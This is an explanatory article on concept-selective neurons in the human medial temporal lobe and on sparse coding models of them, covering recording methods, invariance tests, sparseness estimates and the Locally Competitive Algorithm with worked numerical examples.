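# Sparse coding models of invariant concept-selective units in deep neural networks

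## What concept-selective units and sparse codes are

A concept-selective unit, or concept unit, is an element of an artificial neural network that responds to one person, place or object across different images of it. In the strong case, it also responds to the name. Neuroscientists have recorded human neurons that behave similarly. Sparse coding represents each input with only a few active units from a large pool, and some researchers have used it to try to produce concept units in artificial networks.

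The model for this work was a neuron in an epilepsy patient with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports that the neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters "Halle Berry" on a screen. It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. A detector for some shape or colour would not behave like this, because a face and a string of letters look nothing alike. Neurons of this kind are now called concept cells.

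### Selectivity and invariance

A unit in an artificial neural network outputs one number for each input, called its activation. A high activation means the unit responds strongly, and zero means it does not respond. A unit's selectivity is how few concepts it responds to. Its invariance is how little its response changes when the same concept is presented differently, such as from another angle, in other clothes, or in another modality (photograph, written text, or sound).

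Ison and Quian Quiroga (2008), in *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception*, illustrate the need for both selectivity and invariance with the example of a robot that has to follow Robert de Niro through a film. The robot needs invariance to recognise de Niro from scene to scene, and selectivity to avoid confusing him with Al Pacino. The invented activations below show that a unit can have one property without the other.

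| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halle Berry, photograph 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Halle Berry, photograph 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Halle Berry, printed name | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Jennifer Aniston, photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Jennifer Aniston, printed name | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sydney Opera House, photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Unit B is maximally selective, but it responds to only one photograph. Unit C is perfectly invariant, but its activation carries no information about the input, since a unit stuck at 0.8 would produce the same column. Selectivity and invariance are each easy to achieve alone. Unit A has both, so it is a concept unit in the strong sense. Unit D is a concept unit for photographs only, because its invariance does not extend to other modalities.

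The literature does not always distinguish selectivity from invariance. Quian Quiroga and colleagues call a neuron invariant if it responds "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" to different pictures of one individual or object, so their definition of invariance includes much of selectivity. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, list the two properties separately and extend invariance to include responses to imagining the object.

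### Dense codes, sparse codes and one cell per thing

While selectivity and invariance describe single units, a code is the rule that links each thing to a pattern of active and silent units across the whole population. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) sorts codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units active at any one time. A local code has the lowest ratio, with one unit per thing, like the letter keys of a keyboard. A dense code has the highest, with about half of the units active for any one thing, as in the binary ASCII codes that computers use for characters. A sparse code has a low activity ratio but still uses several units per thing. Földiák rates the three as follows.

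| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of things the code can represent | very low | high | very high |
| Number of associations a memory can store | limited | high | low |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalization | none | good | good |
| Interference | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of faults | none | high | very high |
| Things represented at the same time | unlimited | several | one |

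With 100 units that are either on or off, a local code can distinguish 100 things. A sparse code with exactly five units on for each thing has about 75 million patterns, and a dense code has 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. Most of the dense code's capacity is of no use. Foldiak and Endres (2008) estimate in *Sparse coding* that about 40 extra neurons are enough to multiply a dense code's capacity by the number of moments in a lifetime.

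Interference comes from sharing units. In a local code, items share no units, so learning a new fact about one cannot damage what the network has learned about another. For the same reason, what the network learns about one tiger doesn't help it with the next. In a dense code, all items share units, and Földiák notes that a network usually cannot learn a new association without going through its complete training set again. In a sparse code, learning about one item affects another only to the extent that their patterns overlap.

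A local code can be read from one unit, but reading a dense code requires the whole population. According to Földiák and Endres, a single neuron can't do this once the population exceeds a few thousand, and it may take a network of several layers. Sparse codes are much closer to local codes, because a weighted sum of the activations and a threshold are enough to compute more of the outputs one might want than with a dense code. A sparse code can also represent several items at once, but if too many units are active, some of them will happen to form the pattern of an absent item, which Földiák calls a "ghost" item.

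The local code is better known as the grandmother cell theory. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1960s. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds the brain cells that respond only to a person's mother, however she is shown, and destroys them in Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy can still remember food he ate, but not that his mother cooked it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in a 1967 book. Researchers had by then found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines and edges, with more elaborate preferences at each later stage. Konorski supposed that this progression ends in single "gnostic" units for faces, hands, places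 and so on. As evidence, he cited patients who lose the ability to recognise one category of thing after brain damage.

The usual objection to grandmother cells is that there are not enough neurons, since one would need separate cells for grandmother from the front, in profile and in her favourite dress. Ison and Quian Quiroga answer that invariance removes most of this problem, because a single cell can respond to every view. This is a good answer for multiple views, but the number of different things represented still cannot exceed the number of cells. Invariance also does not protect against damage. If only one cell represents grandmother, losing that cell means losing the concept. This second objection does not apply to Lettvin's story, in which the surgeon had to remove some 18,000 cells.

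In a 1972 paper, the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow took a position between the extremes. He thought that one cell could not carry everything in a percept, and proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells do so together. The name refers to William James's earlier term, a "pontifical" cell, and reflects that there are more cardinals than popes. The paper opens with five "dogmas", reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. According to the fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each standing for events about as complex as those "symbolized by a word".

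Researchers still disagree about where human concept cells belong on this scale. Quian Quiroga and colleagues interpret them as part of a sparse code, because some of the cells responded to two different people and because a short recording session can test only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, replies that a grandmother cell is by definition a cell that stands for a complex concept across modalities, and that concept cells do this. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "grandmother cell". The rest is hard to settle by recording because, as Földiák had pointed out earlier, a cell that responds to one thing among those shown may also respond to things that were not shown. Artificial networks are easier to test because an experimenter can read every unit and keep presenting inputs for as long as computing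 resources allow.

The units in a sparse code need not represent concepts. Suppose each thing in the world were assigned five units drawn at random from a large pool. The code would be sparse, but no unit in it would mean anything, and two similar faces would be no more likely to share units than a face and a teapot. Földiák makes this point and considers what the units stand for much more important than how many are active. So a model of concept cells needs some reason for its units to correspond to real things, in addition to a limit on how many can be active.

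### The sparse coding objective

One such reason is the demand that the code be good enough to rebuild the input. Barlow's second dogma already had the idea in words: the sensory system aims at as complete a representation as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. In the form that Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017), in *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, use, the objective for a single input is

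$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x-\Phi a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert a\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and *a* is the list of activations, one per unit. Φ is the dictionary, which contains one pattern per unit, each the same size as the input. Multiplying each pattern by its unit's activation and adding up the results gives Φ*a*, the reconstruction. The first term is half the squared error between input and reconstruction, summed over all pixels. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, multiplied by a positive number λ. Training adjusts the dictionary as well, to lower the sum of these two terms over the whole training set.

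λ sets the price of activity. At zero there is no pressure toward sparseness at all, and at a very high value the cheapest solution is to leave every unit silent and reconstruct nothing. In between, the penalty works as a threshold. Take a dictionary with a single pattern of length one and an input that is *b* times that pattern, with *b* positive. The cost is ½(*b* − *a*)² + λ|*a*|, and its minimum lies at *a* = *b* − λ if *b* is greater than λ, and at exactly zero otherwise. With λ at 0.3, an input of strength 0.8 gives an activation of 0.5, and an input of strength 0.2 gives none. Weak matches therefore drop out of the code altogether, at the price of shrinking the strong ones a little.

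When patterns overlap, more than one set of activations can rebuild the same image. For example, an image of two pixels, both with brightness 1, can be built from three patterns of length one (left pixel only, right pixel only, and both pixels equally). The first two patterns together rebuild the image perfectly with activations of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. The third rebuilds it just as well by itself with an activation of about 1.41. Both solutions have the same squared error, but for small λ the single unit for the whole has a lower penalty than two units for the parts. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) call a code like this overcomplete because it has more units than the input has effective dimensions.

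With a face in place of the two pixels, the same objective might yield units for whole things. This only works if the dictionary contains a pattern for the whole, which training is unlikely to produce unless the parts often appear together. Földiák describes simulations with an earlier learning rule, from 1990, that are consistent with this. Familiar patterns came to be represented by fewer active units, and new or rare ones by combinations of many.

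Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced this objective in 1996, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. Nearly all the patterns became small oriented edges at various scales, similar to what the cortical cells prefer. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble what any known cell prefers. The main result used the logarithm of 1 + *x*² as the penalty, but two alternatives, including the absolute value, gave similar results.

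A unit that responds to an edge is far simpler than one that responds to Halle Berry, and Olshausen and Field left the more complex responses at later stages of the visual pathway as an open problem. Their formula contains pixels and activations but nothing about identity. Two photographs of the same woman may have few pixels in common, and a photograph and a printed name have practically none, so reconstructing each of them well gives no reason to use the same unit for both. The objective encourages selectivity, but invariance has to come from elsewhere, such as further layers or training on faces and names together.

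Computing a sparse code is harder than writing down its cost function, because when patterns overlap, each unit's best activation depends on all the others. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) computes the code by letting active units inhibit units with similar patterns. The code then has to become invariant, first to the picture and then to the modality. After training a network, researchers need to find any concept units in it and measure how selective and invariant they are. If the network was not built with sparse coding, they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that computes a sparse code of the first network's activations in one forward pass and reconstructs the activations from that code.

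An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a network's output. A unit that stops responding to Halle Berry after a change too slight for a person to notice would be a poor match for the hippocampal neuron. Competition between units may make them more robust. *Beyond $\ell_1$ sparse coding in V1* (2023) cites earlier work in which networks with this kind of inhibition withstood noise and adversarial attacks better than purely feedforward ones.

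## How concept cells are identified in the human brain

Researchers can record single neurons in living people only when surgeons have a medical reason to put electrodes in the brain, which for concept cell studies is epilepsy. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison et al., 2014) reports that drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of patients, and surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings do not locate that tissue clearly enough, surgeons implant thin probes called depth electrodes, often in the MTL, and wait for seizures. Patients can volunteer for experiments during this wait, which lasts from a few days to a couple of weeks. Doctors choose where to place the electrodes on medical grounds alone.

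### From electrodes to sorted spikes

Nine wires, each 40 micrometres thick, run through each hollow probe and stick out a few millimetres beyond its tip. Eight wires record and the ninth serves as a reference, so with eight probes researchers can record from 64 wires at once.

A wire picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of several neurons near its tip. Researchers tell the neurons apart by spike sorting. Software filters the signal, marks every spike that crosses a threshold, and groups the spikes by shape, because spikes from the same neuron look alike. Neurophysiologists call each group a unit, which can be one neuron (a single unit) or several neurons whose spikes the software could not separate (a multi-unit).

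Without sorting, researchers would miss many of the most selective neurons, because these rarely fire. Rey and colleagues describe a wire in the hippocampus that picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. About 1% of them came from a neuron whose response to a picture of the Taj Mahal did not show up in the unsorted signal. Sorting also keeps researchers from mistaking several neurons for one unit with unrelated preferences. *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to Quian Quiroga and colleagues' 2005 paper, describes a neuron that preferred the basketball player Kobe Bryant, recorded on the same wire as one that preferred the actress Jennifer Aniston.

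### Screening, testing and the criterion for a response

With only about half an hour per session, researchers cannot show many views of everything a neuron might respond to. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore ran two sessions on the same day. In the morning screening session, they showed an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, plus some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second, in mixed order. To keep the patients attentive, the researchers had them press a key to report whether the picture showed a human face.

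They then had a few hours to find out which pictures had evoked a response. In *Visual Representations in the Human MTL*, a thesis chapter on the same recordings, Reddy puts the time at three to five hours and adds that the team skipped spike sorting at this stage. They may therefore have missed some of the quietest neurons. In the later testing session, they showed three to eight pictures of each person or thing that had evoked a response, and tried to vary the clothing, size and point of view as much as possible. In 18 of the 21 testing sessions, they also showed written names.

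The researchers counted a unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median over six presentations. They considered the unit to have responded if this median was at least two spikes and exceeded the unit's average count before pictures appeared by more than five standard deviations. Because they used the median, a burst on only one or two presentations could not produce a response by itself. The Aniston neuron averaged 0.02 spikes before pictures appeared, and five standard deviations above that was only 0.82 spikes, so the two-spike minimum was the stricter condition for such a quiet neuron.

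### The 2005 results and the test of invariance

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units in eight patients, of which 343 were single units. In the testing sessions, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures shown.

The best-known example is a neuron in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired for all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston by herself, with about five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after each appeared, and was nearly silent for most others. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. In the same session, a multi-unit in the right hippocampus responded to pictures of the couple but not significantly to those of Aniston by herself.

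The Halle Berry neuron belonged to a different patient. Its response to the Catwoman pictures is especially informative because, as Reddy points out, the mask and costume make the actress unrecognisable. The patient therefore probably had to know who played the part. A multi-unit in another recording responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple in New Delhi, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The two buildings have similar white shells, so shared visual features could explain the response to the photographs, but not the unit's response to the words "Sydney Opera".

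To measure invariance, the researchers used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard measure of how well a signal separates two groups. For the Aniston neuron, the groups were the seven pictures of her alone and the 80 other pictures. The researchers gradually lowered a threshold on the number of spikes from a very high value. At each step, they calculated the share of Aniston pictures above the threshold (the hit rate) and the share of other pictures above it (the false positive rate). Plotting the hit rate against the false positive rate gives the curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen Aniston picture evokes more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 means that the neuron does not distinguish the groups, and an area of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

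The Aniston neuron had an area of 1.00 and the Halle Berry neuron 0.99. The Aniston neuron's area would have been lower if the researchers had counted the pictures of her with Pitt as Aniston pictures instead of "other" pictures.

They then repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of pictures, each as large as the real set. A unit counted as invariant if its real area was larger than all 99. This rules out a unit that responds to only one photograph. If that photograph were one of the seven Aniston pictures, the unit's area would be 0.57, but about eight of the 99 random sets would contain the same photograph and give the same area. A unit that responded to three of the seven and to no other picture would have an area of 0.71 and would almost always pass, so the test does not require a response to every picture of the person.

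Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods. Their areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94, so most separated the two groups almost perfectly. The Kobe Bryant neuron, with an area of only 0.78, also responded to other pictures. Another Aniston neuron also responded to a similar-looking actress from the television series *Friends*, and a Tower of Pisa unit also responded to the Eiffel Tower.

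Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of the eight were multi-units, so the two responses may have come from different neurons. The other two were single units, which makes them better evidence against the idea that each cell represents only one person or object.

The share of invariant units also depends on whether it is calculated from responsive units or from all recorded units. Roy cites an estimate that 40% of MTL cells have this kind of explicit tuning. In the 2005 data, 39% of responsive units were invariant, but only 5% of all recorded units were.

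### Adding written and spoken names

Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person or thing and its written name, but not to other names. Six were in the hippocampus, one in the amygdala and one in the entorhinal cortex, which passes most cortical input on to the hippocampus. Fewer than 1% of the recorded units met the strict definition of a concept cell, which requires a response to the name.

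Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009) extended the test to sound in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. They presented three pictures of each person or object, the written name, and the name spoken by a computer. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to the television host Oprah Winfrey in all of these forms, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to Saddam Hussein's pictures, written name and spoken name, and to nothing else in the session. The researchers also found that such responses can form within a day or two.

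Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found a much larger set of neurons that responded to names in a sleep experiment in Bonn, reported in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They screened 17 patients with 100 to 150 pictures and chose up to 12 that had evoked responses. In the evening, they showed these pictures again, along with their written names, before the patients learned a story built from them. The neuron counts come from that evening and the following morning.

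| | Quian Quiroga and colleagues | Niediek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded units | 993 | 1,415 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 (13%) | 339 (24%) |
| Passed the ROC test of invariance | 51 | not applied |
| Responded to exactly one picture | not given | 314 |
| Also responded to the written name | 8 | 86 |

Niediek and colleagues use the term "concept cell" only for the 86 units that responded to exactly one picture and to its name. These make up 27% of the 314 selective units, whereas in 2005, 6% of responsive units responded to names. The two percentages are not directly comparable because Niediek and colleagues tested each concept with one picture and one name, and did not require a response to several different photographs.

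The Bonn shares also overstate what share of units would respond to random pictures. The researchers chose the 12 pictures because at least one neuron had responded to them that morning, and they recorded from largely the same places in the evening. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) showed every patient the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. Of 4,917 units, 785 (16%) responded to at least one picture. The 12 preselected pictures drew responses from a larger share of units than these 100 did.

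In the Bonn study, 43% of selective units in the amygdala and 32% in the hippocampus also responded to the name, but only 12% did in the parahippocampal cortex, an earlier stage that feeds into the hippocampus through the entorhinal cortex. In the 2005 study, 11 of the 20 responsive units in the parahippocampal region were invariant across pictures, the highest share of any region, but none of the eight units that responded to names were found there. So invariance across pictures does not seem to guarantee invariance across modalities. These regional differences fit the 2009 finding that invariance across modalities increases from earlier to later stages of the MTL.

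### Why one picture in 100 does not show a grandmother cell

A neuron that fires for only one of 100 pictures may also respond to things outside the test, as Földiák warned. Suppose a person knows 10,000 things and a neuron responds to 1% of them, or about 100. If researchers show the person pictures of 100 of these things at random, there is a 37% chance that the neuron responds to exactly one. A true grandmother cell, which responds to just one of the 10,000 things, would have only a 1% chance of responding to any of the pictures.

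A neuron looks even more selective when it is tested with fewer pictures. In the Bonn study, 93% of the responsive units responded to exactly one picture, but each was tested with at most 11 others. A neuron that responds to 1% of all pictures would respond to none of 11 random ones about 90% of the time.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues make a related argument that each neuron probably responds to more than one thing, because they found responsive neurons easily. If each neuron responded to only one thing, half an hour of celebrity pictures would rarely include it. Estimating how many things a neuron responds to requires counting the neurons that did not respond as well as those that did.

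### Waydo's estimate of sparseness

In his thesis, *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*, Waydo (2008) used 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients to estimate the probability *p* that a neuron responds to a randomly chosen picture. If all neurons behave alike, *p* equals the activity ratio of the code. The thesis also presents a learning model of concept cells.

A common measure of sparseness divides the square of a neuron's average firing rate by the average of its squared firing rates. If a neuron is either silent or fires at one fixed rate, this gives exactly *p*, the fraction of pictures that make it fire. Background firing inflates the result. In Waydo's example, a neuron that fires at 5 spikes per second for 5% of pictures and is silent for the rest has a sparseness of 5%. Adding a steady background of one spike per second raises this to 57%, although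 the neuron still responds to the same pictures. On the recordings, the measure averaged 38%, or 17% after Waydo subtracted the background. Both figures are far above the 1.5% of pictures that evoked a response when Waydo counted only those above a threshold of three standard deviations.

He therefore used a binary model, in which a neuron either responds to a picture or does not. If a neuron responds to *k* of *n* pictures, and every value of *p* was equally plausible beforehand, the probability density of *p* is

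$$f(p\mid k)=(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{\,n-k}$$

If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, the curve peaks at 1%, but 95% of the probability lies between about 0.2% and 5.4%, so one neuron provides little information about *p*. Waydo extended the formula to whole sessions, using the number of neurons recorded, the number that responded to at least one picture, and the number of pictures that evoked at least one response. Each unresponsive neuron then counts as evidence for a lower *p*. The model assumes that neurons respond independently and share the same *p*.

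The average estimate was 0.54% with a criterion of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a criterion of three. Waydo concludes that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

The fit to the data is mixed. For an average session of 42 units and 88 pictures, a *p* of 0.54% predicts that about 16 units respond to about 18 pictures. In the actual sessions, about 16 pictures evoked responses, but only 8 units responded on average. Waydo considers the agreement very good, citing how often two neurons responded to the same picture (4.1% of pictures, against a predicted 2.2%). But the shortfall in responsive units suggests that some neurons respond to several pictures while others respond to none, so the estimate is better read as an average over neurons with different values of *p*.

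Silent neurons can bias the estimate of *p* in either direction. Some of the recorded units that never responded may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and counting them makes the estimate too low. When Waydo left out half of the unresponsive units, the estimates rose to 0.9% and 1.8%. But other neurons never fired during a session, so the electrodes could not detect them, and leaving these out makes the estimate too high. In one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a bundle of four wires, yet researchers typically identify only one to five units per electrode. The choice of pictures also raises the estimate, because MTL neurons are more likely to respond to people and places that matter to the patient. Waydo therefore treats his result as an upper bound. That is reasonable if many of the undetected neurons take part in the code and would fire for the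 right picture, but researchers cannot tell from these recordings whether they do.

An independent estimate based on energy use suggests a similar range. Waydo cites Peter Lennie's calculation that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.8 spikes per second per neuron. If an active neuron fires 50 times per second, at most 1.6% of neurons can be active at once. Waydo gives this argument little weight because the brain might have evolved a larger energy supply if a denser code had been more useful.

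Waydo converts the percentage into a number of objects by assuming that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 of them. At 0.54%, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 objects, and each object would activate about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in the MTL of both hemispheres. Across his likely range of 0.2% to 1%, a neuron would respond to between 20 and 300 objects, which makes the code sparse rather than local.

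Converting percentages into numbers of things is the least secure step, because it assumes that the neurons could respond to everything a person can recognise. What these neurons encode is disputed, and Waydo allows that they may instead track a few hundred things that are currently familiar or important. In that case, each neuron might respond to only one or a few of them. The recordings are compatible with this too. If every neuron responded to exactly one thing out of 10,000, an average session would find a responsive unit less than half the time. To get the eight that researchers found, the pool would have to contain only about 470 things. Even then, each thing would activate about two million neurons, so the brain would not depend on a single cell for any of them.

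## Computing a sparse code through competition between units

The recordings show roughly how sparse the code in the human MTL is, but not how a network could compute such a code. The sparse coding objective defines which set of activations is best, but not how to find it. In 2008, Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed the Locally Competitive Algorithm (LCA), in which units compete until they settle on a solution. Paiton (2019) derives LCA from the objective in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, and Kim and colleagues use the same equations in their model of Halle Berry neurons.

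### From the objective to the equation

Let *E* be the cost of a code under the sparse coding objective. Assume that every pattern has length one and that activations cannot be negative. If unit *k* is active, raising its activation slightly lowers the cost at the rate

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_k}=\varphi_k\cdot x-\sum_{j\neq k}(\varphi_k\cdot\varphi_j)\,a_j-a_k-\lambda$$

Here φ<sub>k</sub> is the pattern of unit *k*, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For two patterns of length one, this gives their overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

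In the best code, this rate is zero for every active unit. To get there, LCA gives each unit an internal state *u*<sub>k</sub>, similar to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which takes the place of *a*<sub>k</sub> + λ. The state changes over time according to

$$\tau\,\frac{du_k}{dt}=\varphi_k\cdot x-\sum_{j\neq k}(\varphi_k\cdot\varphi_j)\,a_j-u_k,\qquad a_k=\max(u_k-\lambda,\,0)$$

The first term is the feedforward drive, the match between the input and the unit's pattern, and it stays constant as long as the input does. The sum is the inhibition from other units. Only active units contribute to it, and each subtracts its activation times the overlap between its pattern and the receiving unit's, so units with similar patterns inhibit each other strongly. The last term is a leak that pulls the state back towards zero. Without inhibition, the state would rise until it settled at the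 value of the drive. The time constant τ sets how fast the state changes. The formula on the right applies the threshold λ to the state to give the activation.

If two patterns have a negative overlap, the minus sign turns inhibition into excitation. This happens between the blue and red units in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026), which applies LCA to colours.

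When the states stop changing, the rate above is zero for every active unit. Every silent unit has a state of at most λ, so switching it on would increase the penalty by at least as much as it reduced the error. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of the cost, and with this penalty every local minimum is also a global minimum.

Proving that the states always stop changing is harder. *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* (Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell, 2011) presents a proof for objectives with a single best solution, and shows that under mild conditions the set of active units becomes fixed after a finite time. However, *Sparse Coding by Spiking Neural Networks* (2017) reports major gaps in the convergence proofs that Rozell and colleagues published after introducing LCA. In practice, simulations do settle. For example, when Paiton ran the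 algorithm on 50 natural scenes, the average value of the objective fell.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the same equation differently, from the conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Competition between units follows from those conditions. If the patterns don't overlap, competition is unnecessary and a single feedforward pass is enough.

### An example with two patterns

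Suppose unit 1 has the pattern (1, 0) and unit 2 has the pattern (0.8, 0.6). Both patterns have length one, and their overlap is 0.8. The threshold is 0.1, and the input is (1, 0), the same as unit 1's pattern.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward drive | 1 | 0.8 |
| Activation in a feedforward layer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inhibition once LCA has settled | 0 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| State once LCA has settled | 1 | 0.08 |
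| Activation in LCA | 0.9 | 0 |

A feedforward layer with the same threshold only subtracts 0.1 from each drive, so both units respond strongly. Their reconstruction is (1.46, 0.42), which is far too bright, and the objective is 0.354. In LCA, unit 2's state ends below the threshold, so the reconstruction is (0.9, 0) and the objective is 0.095.

The residual, which is the input minus the reconstruction, shows why unit 2 becomes inactive. With unit 1 at 0.9, the residual is (0.1, 0), and its match with pattern 2 is only 0.08 because unit 1 already accounts for nearly everything in the input that resembles pattern 2. Statisticians call this explaining away. For example, wet grass is much weaker evidence of rain once one knows that the sprinkler was on. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition between LCA units in these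 terms.

More than one unit can stay active despite explaining away. If the input is the sum of the two patterns, (1.8, 0.6), neither pattern can reproduce it alone, and both units settle at about 0.94.

A higher threshold would not give the feedforward layer the same selectivity. Silencing unit 2 in the example would require a threshold of at least 0.8, which would leave unit 1 with an activation of at most 0.2 and make both units miss fainter inputs. In the colour study, the feedforward layer's red and green units both responded to some colours, although people never see a colour as both reddish and greenish. Raising the threshold would have made more colours indistinguishable. With LCA, the red and green units were never active together.

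If the dictionary has a pattern for each of two similar-looking actresses, competition can silence the unit for the wrong one. But if it has no pattern for the first actress, the second actress's unit will respond to her, just as removing unit 1 in the example would raise unit 2's activation from 0 to 0.7. The selectivity of an LCA unit therefore depends on both its own pattern and the other units in the network.

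### Learning the dictionary

So far the patterns have been fixed. To learn them, the network changes each pattern in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error:

$$\Delta\varphi_k=\eta\,(x-\Phi a)\,a_k$$

Each unit's pattern changes by the residual times the unit's activation, scaled by a small learning rate η. The patterns of active units therefore shift to include some of what the reconstruction missed, and those of silent units do not change. Suppose the input in the example is (1, −0.2). Unit 1 again settles at 0.9 and unit 2 at zero, and the residual is (0.1, −0.2). With η at 0.1, pattern 1 moves from (1, 0) to (1.009, −0.018), slightly closer to the direction of the input, while pattern 2 stays the same because unit 2's activation is zero.

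After each update, Paiton rescales every pattern to length one. Otherwise, the network could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the patterns longer and the activations smaller.

Training alternates between two stages. LCA first computes a code for each input in a batch while the dictionary stays fixed. The network then holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary, using the average change over the batch. Paiton and colleagues used batches of 100 inputs. The network needs no labels, because the error comes from comparing each input with its reconstruction. Each stage alone has no false minima, but the combined problem does, so different starting patterns can lead to different dictionaries.

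### Settings that affect the code

Researchers have to choose λ first. Paiton sets it to get the sparsest code that still reaches a minimum reconstruction quality. A λ that is too low gives a code that is not sparse, and one that is too high can leave dead units, which never respond to any input. The learning rule multiplies the residual by the activation, so a dead unit's pattern never changes, and the unit can recover only if other patterns change enough to inhibit it less. Researchers can identify dead units by their activations, which are zero across the whole dataset, and by their patterns, which still look like the random numbers they started with. The right λ also depends on the scale of the input, because halving an image's contrast halves every unit's drive.

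Dictionary size affects how finely the units divide the inputs. The colour study trained dictionaries of four to eight patterns on colours from natural scenes. With six, the patterns lined up with red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. With five, blue and green did not have separate patterns, and with seven, the black pattern split into a brown one and a dark blue or purple one. By analogy, a face dictionary that is too small may use one unit for several people, while one that is too large may use separate units for different views of the same person.

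The patterns in larger dictionaries are also more similar to each other. Paiton trained networks with two, three and four times as many units as pixels, and the angle between each pattern and its nearest neighbour shrank as the dictionary grew. In the extreme case, two patterns are identical, and the objective has the same value whether their activations are 0.9 and 0 or 0.45 and 0.45. A unit's activation is then a poor measure of whether a concept is present, because a duplicate may carry part or all of the response. Duplicates show up as pairs of patterns with an overlap close to 1.

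In a fully connected LCA, each pattern covers the whole input, so the network must learn a separate copy of the same edge for every position. A convolutional LCA applies each small pattern at many positions, with one unit per pattern and position. Paiton measures the size of such a dictionary by dividing the number of patterns by the product of their horizontal and vertical spacing in pixels. For example, 64 patterns placed every two pixels in both directions give 16 units per pixel. In unpublished experiments with Garrett Kenyon's laboratory, a convolutional LCA with overlapping positions reached a lower error and a sparser code than one that coded each patch separately. Paiton suggests that this is because units compete across the whole image. Small patterns are a disadvantage for concept units because each can represent only a small part of a face, unless researchers stack several layers.

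The network also needs enough time to settle. Computers run LCA in small time steps, and *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception* (Kim, Daniali and colleagues, 2020) used 400 per image. In the two-pattern example, when both states start at zero, unit 2 also crosses the threshold because it has not yet received much inhibition. Its activation peaks at about 0.28 after 1.4 time constants and does not return to zero until about 11 time constants. If the computation stopped before then, unit 2 would appear to respond to the input.

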